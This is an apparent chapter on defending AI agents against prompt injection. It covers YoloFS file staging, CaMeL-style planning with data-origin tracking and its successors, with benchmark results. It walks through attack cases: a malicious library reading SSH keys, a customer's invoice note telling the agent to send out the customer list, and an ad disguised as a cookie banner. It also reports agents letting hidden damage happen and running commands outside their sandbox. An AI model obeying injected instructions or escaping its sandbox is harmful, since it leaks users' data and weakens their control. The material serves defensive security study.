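Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. Cowork keeps the user's passwords outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a token with fewer rights. The token is valid for one session, so a thief who obtains it later cannot use it. The company can also cancel it without affecting the user's own login. But an attacker who controls the agent during the session can do everything the token permits. Similarly, a read-only account stops an agent from changing data but does not stop it from leaking what it can read.

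Narrow credentials require some of the same planning as a catalog. Someone has to decide in advance which tables the agent needs, and a task that needs any other table will fail.

### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to avoid having to predict which files a task will need. This Linux file system sits between the agent's commands and the user's disk. The harness starts every command inside it, so no program the agent runs can reach the disk directly. YoloFS works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI.

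Suppose that an agent builds a project and one of the project's software libraries is malicious:

1. The agent runs the build command without asking for approval.
2. The library tries to read the key that the user needs to log in to other computers. No rule covers this file yet, so YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user about this particular file. The user refuses and can make the refusal permanent.
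3. The library also changes the shell's settings. YoloFS writes the new version to a staging area and leaves the original untouched. Programs in the session see the new version.
4. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed and which access it blocked. The agent sees that a build shouldn't touch these files, returns to the previous snapshot and tries another library.
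5. At the end, the user reviews all remaining changes and applies or discards them. The agent can't do either.

Staging lets the user discard an agent's changes, but it can't undo the agent's reading of a secret such as a key, so YoloFS requires permission before a program reads a sensitive file. Returning to a snapshot doesn't erase later changes, so the agent can go forward again if going back was a mistake.

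The researchers tested the undo function on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant only to format code deleted the documentation. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, for example when a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original. Those changes were still in the staging area, so a user could have rejected them.

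Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the remaining one. In all 11, Codex CLI asked for permission to leave its sandbox but didn't say what the command would do. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and an unexpected deletion would be harder to spot in a list of thousands of changed files.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each consisting of one operation, such as copying a file:

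| | Success rate | Questions to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex CLI | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's questions by more than half without reducing its success rate. Codex CLI asked just as rarely, but it needed 1.8 tool calls per task instead of 1.1, because commands often failed inside the sandbox and it ran them again outside. The test program answered yes to every question, so the results don't show whether people make better decisions about files than about commands. People may also approve the final list of changes as carelessly as they approve commands.

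YoloFS barely slows down file operations. In a test on the Linux kernel's source code, applying more than 100,000 files at the end added 3.5 seconds. But YoloFS controls only files, so it can't undo an email or a payment, and a company still needs network and account limits for those.

### Confining programs to approved functions

These measures let the agent keep its shell but restrict what the shell can reach. The alternative is to let the model write programs that can call only approved functions. Programmatic tool calling works this way if the sandbox has no other connections, as in the first version of Code Mode. This can reduce performance substantially. In the simulated software company, programs that called tools from a typed catalog scored about 21 points below bash.

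Neither approach stops a prompt injection from misusing the agent's permissions. Li and colleagues point out that a sandbox adds no second level of permission inside the agent.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to prevent this by tracking where data came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A planning model writes a program from the user's request, without access to outside data. A quarantined model reads the outside data but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records the origin of every value, and checks a set of rules before each tool call.

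Suppose that the user asks the agent to tell Anna in accounts what a customer wrote on invoice 1047. In simplified form, the planning model might write this:

```python
anna = get_employee(name="Anna")
invoice = get_invoice(number="1047")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this note.", invoice["note"])
send_email(to=anna["email"], subject="Invoice 1047", body=summary)
```

If the note contains an instruction to send out the customer list, the planning model never reads that instruction, so it doesn't add the step to the program. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return text, so at worst Anna gets a misleading summary.

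The rules protect the values that go into each call. The company could forbid sending email to any address taken from text a customer wrote. But if the user asks the agent to reply to a new address given in the note, the rule blocks that email too. The interpreter records where the address came from, but this doesn't show whether the customer is honest.

### CaMeL's task success

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL keeps task performance comparable while stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with prompt injections. Later tests found much larger losses in task performance.

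*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested CaMeL against 629 attacks, and none succeeded. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks, where it also blocked every attack but completed 18 of 48 attempts with its rules on. Makers of rival systems ran both tests, and the SecureClaw test required adapting CaMeL's code to a different set-up, so CaMeL might do better with more careful tuning.

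Part of the loss comes from planning without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without any rules on industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers first had to add exact descriptions of every tool's output.

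CaMeL's rules also lowered its performance in the banking test, where it did about twice as well with them off. But turning them off exposed a different weakness in a task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that read the instructions and called whichever tool they named. This loop turned the approved functions into a general-purpose tool, so anyone who could change the file could choose among all of them.

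CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types. If an employee pastes in an attacker's prompt, as in Anthropic's exercise, the planning model will treat it as a legitimate request. Only a rule about where the data may go could then stop the leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies this gap and two others: manipulated output, like the misleading summary for Anna, and side channels, which leak information indirectly.

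### Successors in 2026

Randori, the agent in *The LLMbda Calculus*, allows exceptions in a plan. For example, the plan can mark the payment details in a bill as trusted before the agent reads the file. Randori completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its rules on, and only two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without exceptions, Randori blocked this attack, but it could no longer do tasks that depend on instructions in a file.

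When one agent gives work to another, it might include a summary of outside data in its instructions, and the second agent's planning model would then treat commands hidden in that summary as a legitimate request. Multi-CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues developed, prevents this by passing outside data separately, so the second planning model never sees it. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and none with Multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, the change lowered task success by another 3.2 points.

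The 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without protection, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. For a company using either of these newer models, the benchmark shows little security gain to offset the tasks the agent no longer completes. But the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. Anthropic reports that in another test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5% to 6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. Stronger protection is therefore most valuable where an attacker can keep trying and one success would cause serious harm.

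Applying CaMeL to computer use is harder because a rule can check the recipient of `send_email` but not what a click will do. The planning model must also plan for screens it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that plans grew from about five tool calls in AgentDojo to 41 on OSWorld, with nearly as many branches. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection, the protected version solved 62 (57%) within five attempts but only 31 (28%) on the first.

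An attacker can also steer the agent into an existing branch of the plan. Many plans include a step for closing cookie banners, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. Their extra checks, which compared the screen with the page's code or asked another model, didn't reliably prevent this.

Other systems give up some certainty to finish more work. SecureClaw keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model sees each result before choosing its next action. *Kairos* (2026) enforces its rules at the boundary between the agent and the system it acts on. Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% while completing 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% for the unprotected agent. On a second, more open-ended benchmark, it reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. Task completion on that benchmark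 fell mainly during attacks, when Kairos completed 37.1% of the user's tasks, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent.

AgentDojo gives agents typed tools, so its results are weak evidence about agents with a shell. CaMeL's interpreter can track a value through the planning model's program, but it could no longer do so if that program passed the value to an arbitrary shell command. A company that wants this tracking has to give up the unrestricted shell, at least for the part of the job that needs protection.

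Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Whether that is acceptable depends on the product. An invoice agent loses little, because the company knows its tasks in advance. Cowork and OpenClaw would lose more, because people use them for tasks that nobody listed beforehand.

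A company can also split the work between two agents. One could analyse copies of the invoices with a full shell, in a sandbox without internet access or passwords. The other could send the reminders through a confined program that takes amounts and addresses directly from the accounting system. If a hidden instruction misled the first agent, that agent could spoil the analysis, but it couldn't email anyone or change the original invoices.
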